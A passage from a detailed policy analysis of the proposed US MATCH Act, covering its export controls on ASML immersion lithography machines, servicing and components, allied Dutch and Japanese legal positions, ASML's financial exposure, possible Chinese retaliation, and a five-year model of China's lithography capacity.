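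An ally also couldn't avoid the American controls for long by agreeing to a rule and then licensing freely. If an ally adopts matching controls, the United States may lift its own for goods from that country. If officials later find that the ally has materially weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", they have 60 days to reimpose the American ones. That clause covers actual approvals as well as the stated review policy, which makes sense given how much American approvals have varied under a presumption of denial.

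To get the 60-day extension, the Secretary of Commerce must certify that it serves national security and that an allied government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward controls at least as strict. The Secretary must also tell Congress what officials have done to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling in the meantime.

The amendment has no such safeguard for the first 240 days. China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024. At that pace it would receive about 37 more in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300 days, and buyers who know a deadline is coming tend to buy faster. ASML's capacity and existing Dutch licensing would limit the rush, but the choice of deadline still changes the total by a few dozen machines.

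The extension could also put American companies at a disadvantage, because it postpones only the deadline for certifying what allies have done. Commerce would still have to publish its rules for American equipment by day 240, so American toolmakers might face new controls up to two months before their Dutch and Japanese rivals. Baumgartner's drafters seem to have seen this risk, because the amendment forbids using the extension in a way that harms American technology leadership. A separate clause says that nothing in the act directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allied controls don't match in practice. This is reassuring for Applied Materials and Lam Research, but an administration that disliked the act could also cite the clause as a reason to hold back.

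The act would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, around the latest date by which UBS expects Chinese companies to reach high-volume production of immersion machines. Obligations that had already arisen would survive. BIS could probably keep the controls in place under its general authority, since it has imposed presumptions of denial by regulation before, but after that it would be free to drop them.

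### Reaching machines built in the Netherlands

In 2019 the United States couldn't stop the sale of a Dutch EUV machine under its own law because American parts made up too little of its value. The MATCH Act takes care of this with a very wide definition of what American rules can cover. The June amendment includes any foreign-made item that falls into one of these groups:

- It is the direct product of American software or technology, or comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is. This is the logic of the foreign direct product rule.
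- It contains more than zero percent of controlled American content.
- It contains integrated circuits, wherever made, that someone presumptively designed or produced with American technology, software or equipment.

An immersion machine costs roughly $55 million to $80 million, so under the ordinary 25% threshold it would need about $14 million to $20 million in controlled American parts before American rules applied. Under the act, a single part would be enough. Even a machine with no American parts would fall under the third group because of the chips inside it. BIS made the same argument in December 2024 before exempting the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. The act would let Commerce remove those exemptions.

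If the officials couldn't certify that every ally had acted, the Secretary of Commerce would have to extend American controls to the holdouts. The Secretary could require an American license to ship an ASML machine from the Netherlands to China, or could restrict exports of American parts for the machines. For example, sending one of Cymer's light sources from California to the Netherlands is an American export, so Commerce could allow it on the condition that the light source not end up in an immersion machine for China. This wouldn't require American jurisdiction over the machine itself.

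The amendment calls for controls "prohibiting" exports from a holdout country to factories on the key facility list. An ally that imposed its own controls would only have to require a license for these exports, with a presumption of denial, so it would keep a little more discretion by cooperating.

BIS would also write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. These letters would make it hard for the executives to claim ignorance later. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

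### Servicing

The act also covers servicing, because a presumption of denial for new machines does not affect those already in China. It defines servicing broadly: installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, testing, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether an engineer does the work on site or remotely.

Installation is important on that list because current American rules let a fab move stockpiled machines from a warehouse to their intended building without a new license. If ASML needed a license to install them, delivered machines might stay in their crates. The act could therefore offset some of the stockpiling that its deadline allows, unless the fab found someone else to install the machines.

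How officials would judge an application to service a machine is less clear. The bill as introduced set a license requirement and a policy of denial for both exports and servicing. The April substitute and the June amendment define countrywide controls with "a policy of presumption of denial" for exports, reexports and transfers, but only "licensing requirements for servicing". The provisions on key facilities follow the same pattern. Read alone, these clauses require a license for servicing but leave the review policy open, so Commerce could choose case-by-case review.

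A clause about reporting to Congress suggests the opposite. Officials have to certify that export licenses face a presumption of denial and that servicing licenses for key facilities "are reviewed under the same standard". That standard is probably the presumption of denial. The phrase could also mean that American and allied officials should apply the same standard as each other, but that reading is less natural.

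Officials would probably presume denial of licenses for servicing at SMIC, CXMT and the other key facilities because of a reporting clause. For ordinary Chinese fabs making mature chips, the June amendment requires a license to service an immersion machine but sets no presumption. ASML might keep servicing hundreds of machines at these fabs, if Commerce or the Dutch government licensed it, or might lose that work within a year. Congress would be leaving officials to choose between outcomes with very different consequences for chip production.

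Two smaller problems suggest that the drafters gave servicing less attention than sales. The certification is due at 180 days, two months before the deadline for the rules it must describe, so officials may be unable to make the first one. The exception for foreign-owned fabs covers "exports" to those fabs but doesn't mention servicing. Under a literal reading, Samsung could receive a new machine for its existing Chinese plant free of the countrywide control, but the engineer installing it would need a license. Congress presumably doesn't intend that, and Commerce could fix it in the regulations.

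### Components

China's toolmakers still depend on foreign parts, and the act treats components almost as strictly as whole machines. During the 90-day review, officials would have to consider electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer flat with an electric charge), deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and certain power equipment. To leave any of these off the list, they would have to explain how they decided and certify that the government has no information suggesting the item belongs there. That certification would be difficult to make, so most of these components would probably end up under the countrywide control.

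The rule on key facilities would also require licenses for unlisted parts. It counts every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment as a key facility, so a supplier of lenses or lasers to SMEE or Aishengna would need a license even if the part were not on the list. The Japanese parts reportedly inside Aishengna's immersion machine could fall under this rule if Japan adopted matching controls or if the United States claimed jurisdiction over them.

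The April substitute covered components more broadly than the June amendment. Its minimum list included all subsystems, parts and software that were contained in chipmaking equipment or needed to make it, and that already faced a presumption of denial for a country of concern under American or allied rules. The June amendment omits that category and instead covers the components named in entries 3B001 and 3B002, plus any the review adds.

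### How the versions differ

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the version of the MATCH Act in the December bill was softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

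Much of the softening happened within three weeks of the bill's introduction.

| | As introduced, April 2 | Substitute, April 20 | Amendment, June 16 | Defense bill, December 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review policy for exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Not given in press reports |
| Deadline for rules | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Extension for allies | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | Not given in press reports |
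| Immersion machines | All, by name | All, by dropping the overlay test | All, by dropping the overlay test | Named |
| Etching tools | Two types named | Those on the control list | Those on the control list | Not among the tools in press reports |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | License required | License required | Restricted; review policy not given |

The change from a policy of denial to a presumption of denial brought the bill into line with the NSCAI's 2021 proposal.

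The longer deadline matters more to allied governments than the table suggests. The original bill allowed 150 days and a 90-day extension, or 240 in all. The April substitute made 240 days the ordinary deadline and allowed up to 300. The December bill seems to return to a shorter deadline. According to 부산일보, Commerce must issue its rules within 150 days of enactment and extend American controls to equipment from allies whose own controls lag behind. If the President signed the bill on December 20, 2026, for example, the rules would be due on May 19, 2027, rather than on August 17 under a 240-day deadline.

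The original also named tools for etching and filling the vertical channels in stacked memory, cobalt deposition equipment, and cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperature. Later versions no longer named these tools, although control-list entry 3B001 covers some etching and deposition tools anyway. Besides immersion machines, the December bill instead lists advanced hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding equipment, which joins stacked chips to each other. Both lists target the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which several analysts consider China's tightest bottleneck, but at different steps. Losing access to a bonding tool could hurt a fab short of HBM more than losing an immersion machine.

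The substitute also narrowed the definition of a restricted factory. The original bill covered any facility that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or certain other companies owned or had ever owned, and extended to their joint ventures and research partners. The substitute no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong, and it dropped the joint ventures and former owners. This made it easier for Chinese companies to set up new firms that the end-user control doesn't reach. That gap matters less for immersion machines because the countrywide control covers them.

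Commerce also gained influence at the expense of the other departments. Under the original bill, Commerce and State officials would have granted an extension jointly, and only if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed. The April substitute gave the decision to the Secretary of Commerce but still required the agreement of the other three departments. The June amendment requires the Secretary only to decide "in coordination with" them, which is usually a weaker requirement than consent. House staff had earlier complained about Commerce's power over licensing for much the same reason.

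The December bill probably follows the June amendment on the most important point, the review policy. Both have an exception for foreign-owned fabs with nearly the same terms, and in the June amendment those terms were part of the definition that contains the presumption of denial. Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026) reports that the restrictions could affect ASML's maintenance work in China as well as its sales of less advanced machines, but doesn't give the standard for a license.

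### Where the bill stands

The defense bill met opposition that had little to do with lithography. In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). By then the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips were part of the negotiations over the defense bill, and the Chinese government had denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

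The measures gained momentum in December because of Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions from senators about whether the company had knowingly helped AI chips reach China. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed shortly before the hearing to let the three measures into the defense bill. Lawmakers of both parties then rallied behind them. The lithography provisions thus benefited from a scandal over a different product, which is better evidence of the mood in Congress than of the MATCH Act's merits.

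On the morning of December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the act might be postponed until the following year. That evening Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which is more than 4,000 pages long and includes the act.

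As of December 9, the House had not yet voted on that text. A vote was possible that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was seeking changes. The Senate also has to approve the bill and the President has to sign it. Inclusion in the House's final version makes passage likely but not certain. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to strip another measure on AI chips, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

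If the bill passed, the administration would still have considerable discretion over how to apply it. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told members of the Dutch parliament on December 9 that it was unclear whether the administration would carry out the act, and noted that the act calls for consultation with partners such as the Netherlands. ASML has reason to hope for leniency, but his doubt is reasonable. The June amendment uses mandatory language throughout, but it sets no separate date by which American controls on a holdout's machines must take effect. It lets officials keep their certifications confidential, so the public might not learn whether they considered Dutch controls good enough. It also applies a provision of the 2018 export control law that exempts such decisions from ordinary rulemaking procedure and most judicial review. If Commerce missed a deadline,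 a lawsuit would have little chance of success, and enforcement would fall mainly to Congress.

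## Whether the Netherlands and Japan would apply the rule

An American presumption of denial for immersion machines would stop very few sales on its own. No American company makes the machines, and since December 2024 the United States has exempted most shipments from the Netherlands and Japan from its licensing requirements. The MIT Center for International Studies argues that the United States can't substantially slow China's technological progress without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Stopping the sales of immersion machines would require the Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse licenses, or the United States to force Dutch and Japanese companies to obey American rules.

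The United States has relied on persuasion before. It tightened its own controls in October 2022 without a promise that the Netherlands and Japan would follow, and reached a deal with them in late January 2023. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a CSIS analysis reposted by 6do.world. Japan's controls took effect about six months after the deal and the Dutch ones about seven. The December bill would give allies 150 days, or about five months. That is tight but not impossible, because in September 2024 the Dutch government announced its control on older models only one day before it took effect.

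### What Dutch, EU and Japanese law allows

*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts export controls into four kinds: controls on listed goods, particular users, particular uses and services. The Dutch and Japanese controls on immersion machines are mainly controls on listed goods. These apply to every buyer, so both governments already have the legal basis to require a license for all exports of these machines to China.

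The EU's common list didn't cover immersion machines in 2023, so the Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation to control them. That article lets a member state require a license for unlisted goods or prohibit their export, but only for reasons of public security or human rights. The government therefore couldn't ban the machines just to protect European chipmakers or to please an ally.

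Dutch law also allows something close to a presumption of denial. Under the general law on administrative decisions, a minister can publish a policy rule for deciding a class of applications. Officials must follow it unless special circumstances would make the result disproportionate for someone affected. If the rule were to refuse licenses for immersion machines to China, ASML would therefore have to show why its case was special. ASML could challenge a refusal in court, and officials would still have to weigh the factors listed in the EU regulation, such as the intended use and the risk of diversion.

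The EU could ban the exports through sanctions, as it has done for many goods bound for Russia, but all 27 member states would have to agree. None has proposed such a ban for lithography machines.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires the trade ministry's permission to export listed goods if the exports could threaten international peace and security. The cabinet can also prohibit exports to a country, and it has banned all trade with North Korea since 2009. Japanese law could therefore allow a general refusal for one type of machine, although the ministry now assesses applications individually.

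In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments both controlled immersion machines that were not on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that neither government can control goods the arrangement doesn't cover. The paper is more convincing when it says that both governments prefer to act through Wassenaar and that joining a small group with binding rules on immersion machines would require a slow political process at home.

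These laws cover servicing less completely. The Dutch government can require licenses for spare parts, software and technical data because they are exports. The EU's rules on technical assistance, which would cover an engineer's work on site, mainly concern weapons and military uses. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that the Netherlands still allows servicing and repair in China. If the Dutch government wanted to match the American bill, it might find it easier to refuse licenses for new machines than to stop repairs of old ones.

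### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government's main objection is that the United States would be deciding Dutch policy. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said, "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy" (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen made the same point in Beijing on November 25, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

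The second objection is that the bill is unnecessary. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and pointed to existing rules and agreements. The Dutch had also tried to show goodwill in June by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. According to Darroch, the government hoped this would convince Congress that it didn't need to restrict ASML further.

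Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). That warning was probably too pessimistic, because the June amendment's countrywide control excludes dry machines, which ASML could keep selling to many Chinese mature-chip fabs. But ASML could lose the more valuable part of its business there.

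Dutch ministers lobbied in Washington in June, their second visit in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In early December, the Dutch parliament argued in a letter to Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned two more days of talks in Washington from December 9.

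Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Germany has its own commercial interest because Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf supply ASML. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

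Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that Šefčovič also said the EU's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That may be true if leakage means machines going to China in breach of the rules, but the American complaint is mostly about machines that the rules allow. The commissioner offered closer coordination "on an equal footing", so the Commission seems to object more to the method than to tighter controls.

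*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that if the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it. Washington might agree. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that the White House would have discretion over enforcement and that President Trump wants good relations with China. But the administration could abandon a promise not to enforce the law at any time.

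### Japan's position

The Japanese government appears to have said much less in public than the Dutch government. Japan has little to lose on immersion machines, because Nikon sells so few. Tokyo Electron has more to lose, since it dominates the market for the machines that coat and develop wafers, and the bill's end-user control could stop it from supplying SMIC's older fabs.

CSIS doubts that Japanese domestic politics favor closer cooperation with Washington, partly because of President Trump's recent comments about Japan. But Japan acted before the Netherlands in 2023, and it also belongs to Pax Silica. It would probably follow the Dutch on immersion machines. A Japanese refusal would achieve almost nothing while ASML kept selling them to China, but if ASML stopped, Japan would lose little by refusing a few Nikon machines and would close the only alternative supply.

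### The American sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors argue that foreign toolmakers should face the same limits as American ones. Since 2022, American companies have needed licenses to service equipment at China's advanced fabs, while ASML's engineers have been able to keep working on many machines there. In 2024, ASML sold almost four times as much to Chinese companies on American restricted lists as the three big American toolmakers combined.

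This argument works better for servicing, and for tools that American companies also make, than for new immersion machines. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so banning its sales to a 28 nm fab doesn't put it on an equal footing with anyone. Dutch critics also question American consistency, pointing out that Nvidia could keep selling advanced chips to China by giving the American government a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

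For immersion machines, the sponsors have a better argument, which is that controls on named fabs have failed. According to IO+, China bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026. Suri (2026), in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis for the consultancy Capstone, describes "wafer bridges", which Chinese chipmakers use to split advanced production among several facilities and get around controls on particular buildings and tools. Under a countrywide refusal, regulators would not need to find out which building a machine was really for.

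John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, has also tried to persuade the Dutch that they share an interest in the bill. He told Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If that is right, a more cautious Dutch policy only delays the loss of the Chinese market. But that doesn't mean ASML should give up the sales now, especially if staying in the market discourages Chinese fabs from buying domestic machines.

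### What the United States can withhold from ASML

American leverage over ASML depends on parts made in the United States. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, and ASML makes modules for its machines in Wilton, Connecticut. If the Commerce Department allowed the light sources to be exported only if they were not used in immersion machines for China, ASML would need to find another light source for those machines or give up the sales.

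The bill's broad version of the foreign direct product rule would let the United States claim jurisdiction over the finished machine as well. Suri notes that earlier uses of the rule against chipmaking equipment were much narrower.

American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, so ASML could owe $140 million for one $70 million machine. The Commerce Department can also bar a company from receiving American goods. ASML could hardly ignore that threat, because it uses American light sources in its EUV machines too. But a full ban would be hard to carry out, because without those parts ASML would struggle to supply TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, or Intel's fabs in the United States. A ban only on parts for machines going to China is more believable.

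The United States has already used a claim of jurisdiction to get the Netherlands to impose an export control. In 2024, the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i machines. It didn't have to adopt the American presumption of denial as part of the deal, and it might hope to make a similar deal again.

### Limits to that leverage

A Dutch court has rejected this kind of American claim before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies, including subsidiaries of American ones, from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, therefore held back an order of seismic equipment. Its French customer sued, and a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver, finding that the United States had no jurisdiction under international law. The administration lifted the sanctions two months later, after several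 European governments had resisted them.

ASML couldn't rely on such a ruling to protect it in the United States, where it has factories, staff and customers. The EU can forbid companies to comply with particular foreign laws by adding those laws to its blocking statute, but the statute has worked badly. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran even though the statute forbade them to comply. A European legal challenge would therefore do more to embarrass the US government than to let ASML sell. ASML would also have little to argue in American courts, because the bill limits judicial review.

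A company can also try to remove the American parts. ECIPE's *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation* and Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* both warn that unilateral American controls encourage foreign companies to do this. The Japanese company Gigaphoton, which competes with Cymer, is an obvious alternative supplier of immersion light sources. Suri thinks designing out American technology altogether would be extremely challenging. Replacing one expensive part might take a machine out of American jurisdiction under a 25% threshold, but under the bill's zero threshold ASML would have to replace every American part and every chip made with American tools. The warning seems more relevant to companies designing new products over the next decade than to ASML's existing machines.

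The damage to cooperation may matter more. Dutch officials withhold EUV machines and license the newer immersion models. They know ASML well and can stop a shipment in the Netherlands. If they cooperate grudgingly, American officials will find it harder to learn where machines and parts go. CSIS adds that BIS has lost many of its experienced negotiators, cut back contacts with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. It may therefore struggle to negotiate matching controls in 150 days, even with allies who want them.

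Reiners thinks that forcing Europe to copy American policy would strengthen politicians who are hostile to the United States or friendly to China. European governments worry about Chinese overcapacity and their own dependence on Chinese supplies, but they don't generally share Washington's aim of holding back Chinese AI. That also makes it harder to persuade them to adopt a control that serves this aim and costs a European company money.

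### The money at stake for ASML

China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected sales in 2026, down from 27% of revenue in 2025 by CSIS's figures. Estimates of how much the bill puts at risk differ partly because they cover different things:

| Estimate | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, via ABC News | €5 billion to €7 billion ($5.4 billion to $7.6 billion) | Sales in China under threat |
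| Suri | Up to $8 billion | Revenue from China |
| Het Financieele Dagblad, via IO+ | Up to $9 billion | All sales in China |
| Het Financieele Dagblad, via IO+ | $1 billion to $1.5 billion | Servicing only |

The highest figure is close to ASML's total sales in China, which made up 27% of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales, or €8.8 billion (about $9.6 billion). ASML would lose that much only if it also lost its dry machine sales and all its service work there. Morningstar's range is more plausible for a ban centered on immersion machines. The roughly 90 immersion machines that China bought in 2024, an exceptionally busy year, would have cost about $5 billion to $7 billion.

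Morningstar, an investment research firm, also thought demand was strong enough for ASML to "redirect most of that demand somewhere else". The memory market supports this view. CSIS reports that memory prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and that data centers would take 70% of the year's memory supply. Manufacturers in South Korea, Japan and the United States need immersion machines to expand, so they could take many of the machines China couldn't buy.

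JP Morgan was less optimistic. Darroch reports that in early December the bank cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected Chinese demand for older machines to dry up. If China would otherwise have provided a fifth of that revenue, the bank expects ASML to lose about half of its Chinese revenue and not replace it elsewhere. Timing may explain the difference. Other customers can buy the machines during a boom, but in 2023 they cut their investment and China made up the shortfall. ASML also can't shift its service income to other customers, because the machines that need servicing are already in Chinese fabs.

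Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*, reports that ASML criticized the bill more strongly as the vote approached, warning of knock-on effects throughout the chip industry. For the Dutch government, too, the financial loss seems serious but bearable, at least while the boom lasts. Chinese retaliation could spread the losses well beyond ASML.

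### How China could retaliate

China has denounced the bill and prepared legal tools for responding to it. In April 2026 it issued supply chain security regulations that, according to CSIS, combine its export controls and its measures against foreign sanctions in a single framework. IO+ reports that foreign companies could face heavy penalties under decrees adopted this year if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

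Those decrees could leave ASML unable to obey both American and Chinese rules. If it had a contract to maintain a 1980i at a Chinese fab and the United States forbade the work, for example, refusing to send an engineer would break Chinese rules. China would have to be careful about punishing the company, though, because Chinese fabs still want ASML's dry machines and any servicing that remains legal.

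Restricting raw material exports would be a less awkward way for China to retaliate. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies lost supplies too. Reiners thinks China might punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with the United States.

The Dutch have already experienced Chinese retaliation. In 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips based in the Netherlands, partly under American pressure, according to CSIS. China's response caused shortages that shut down Honda plants as far away as Mexico. The chips were cheap and old, but carmakers couldn't quickly replace them.

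China is already putting pressure on Japan. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organizations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, to pay deposits of up to 99.2% (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). China cited national security for the first measure and unfairly low prices for the second, so neither was openly a response to the American bill. But they show that China can hurt Japanese companies through measures unrelated to lithography.

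Fear of Chinese retaliation could lead the Dutch government to refuse to adopt a presumption of denial, which the bill's drafters didn't intend. If the United States then imposed the rule on ASML, the machines would still stay out of China, and Dutch ministers could tell Beijing that they had fought it. Adopting the presumption would keep licensing under Dutch control, but China would hold the Dutch government responsible. It would draw less attention to formally keep case-by-case review but stop approving the licenses, as the Netherlands has done with EUV machines since 2019.

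## The likely effect on Chinese chip production

If the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling immersion machines to China, Chinese chip production would not fall immediately, because fabs would keep using the machines they already have. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* makes this point about the existing controls, which restricted new sales but left previously purchased machines running. An estimate of what a presumption of denial would do therefore has to start with the machines already in China.

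### The size of the fleet

The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to end all exports of immersion machines to China. According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), CTS counts 343 machines delivered from 2012 to early 2026. Of these, 270 are NXT:1980i machines, 22 are NXT:2050i and six are NXT:2000i. The other 45 are presumably older models. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 270 NXT:1980i machines can make 7 nm chips, which is consistent with their overlay.

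Other figures are consistent with this count. AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet machines from 2021 to 2024. That figure must cover only immersion machines, because China bought about 247 lithography machines of all types from ASML in 2024 alone. CTS estimates another 89 for 2025, and TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a figure of 95. That makes roughly 270 machines since 2021 and leaves about 70 of the count for the previous nine years, which is plausible given how little China bought then. The pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein estimates the fleet at 350 machines, worth more than $25 billion.

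Some of these writers may be repeating each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ASML's published accounts don't confirm the CTS purchase figures. WinFuture describes the 343 machines in CTS's total both as delivered to China and as owned by Chinese chipmakers, so the total may include machines in Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants. Nobody outside the industry knows how many are running. Still, 343 is a much better starting point than the 600 that circulated in 2023. ASML explained that 600 was its target for worldwide annual production capacity, which was mistranslated as the number of machines for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

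### A five-year model

A simple calculation shows how the fleet might change from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031. Capacity is the number of wafer passes that all the immersion machines in China can make in a year:

capacity = machines × share of time running × 2.4 million passes

The 2.4 million figure is the maximum for one machine running nonstop. The three cases are the present rules, a presumption of denial that stops all new machines, and the same presumption with all servicing stopped as well.

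| Assumption | Present rules | No new machines | No new machines or servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines at the start of 2027 | 390 | 390 | 390 |
| Imports a year | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines retired each year | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of time running | 75% | 75% | Falls 6 points a year, from 75% to 45% |

The starting figure is CTS's 343 machines plus 50 for 2026, without subtracting the few that fabs retired that year. China bought about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, but its share of ASML's machine sales fell from 33% in 2025 to 19% and then 14% in the first two quarters of 2026. Half the 2025 share of a somewhat larger total suggests about 50 machines for 2026. The present-rules case keeps imports at about 50 a year. That may be too low, since ASML's chief executive expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang.

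A retirement rate of 2% is low because most of the fleet is young. CNAS writes that ASML's servicing can extend a machine's life to 30 years. The figures for a fleet without servicing are guesses. CNAS cites one semiconductor expert who says the machines need ASML's maintenance about every six months. CNAS concludes that withdrawing this maintenance would "significantly degrade" the fleet in a year, but doesn't say by how much.

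The model also assumes that the rule takes effect at the start of 2027, several months before the December bill would require it, and that nothing gets around it. It counts no Chinese-made machines and treats all models as equally fast. Setting capacity at the start of 2027 to 100, the results are:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | Machines left, end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 111 | 132 | 152 | 593 |
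| No new machines | 98 | 94 | 90 | 352 |
| No new machines or servicing | 83 | 55 | 35 | 230 |

Without new machines, capacity would be 10% lower after five years than at the start. Most of the loss would be forgone growth, since capacity would rise by about half under the present rules. A presumption of denial that covered only sales would therefore leave the fleet of machines roughly the same size, but the fleet would shrink if servicing were also withheld.

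The assumptions don't all matter equally:

| Assumption | Case it affects | Range | Capacity at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | Present rules | 25 to 90 a year | 121 to 201 |
| Retirements | No new machines | 5% to none a year | 77 to 100 |
| Damage from losing servicing | No new machines or servicing | Severe to mild | 16 to 71 |

In the mild version, Chinese engineers cope fairly well, so fabs retire 4% of machines a year and the rest still run 65% of the time at the end. In the severe version, fabs lose a fifth of their machines each year, and by the end the rest run half as much as they do now. The results of the two versions differ by a factor of more than four, so the most important assumption is what happens to the machines without ASML. Imports change the result by more points, but they determine how much growth China would have had, and no plausible level of imports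 makes capacity fall.

Without new machines, capacity would decline by 10% whether the starting fleet was 390 machines or 300. The number of machines in storage makes more of a difference. If 50 of the 390 were still in crates, only 340 would be working at first, and installing the rest would leave capacity 4% higher at the end of 2031 than at the start, even with no imports. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the hoarded machines should be enough for several years of expansion. The bill would also require a license for installation, but a fab that finished installing its machines before the rules took effect would not need one.

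These results are hard to reconcile with Suri's forecast that a well-enforced export ban would "effectively cripple" China's production of leading-edge logic at scale. A ban could have that effect if China needed new machines for that production, or if the ban also stopped maintenance. But a ban on sales alone leaves China with many times more machines than its current advanced production requires.

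### AI chips would have first claim on the machines

An NXT:1980i that prints 28 nm chips can also print 7 nm ones, so Chinese fabs could respond to a shortage by using more of their machines for advanced chips. Judging from the arithmetic, China could probably expand 7 nm production this way for some years, at the expense of other chips, although AI Futures Project writes that it can't do so without imports or better domestic machines.

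By the earlier estimates, one immersion machine can process between 2,800 and 5,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. China reportedly aims to raise its advanced output from under 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000. The extra 80,000 would need 16 to 29 machines, or 32 to 58 if the fabs doubled the number to allow for spares and uneven workloads. The doubled range is 8% to 15% of the fleet in the model. China now imports about that many machines a year. Without imports, it would have to take them from storage or divert them from other production.

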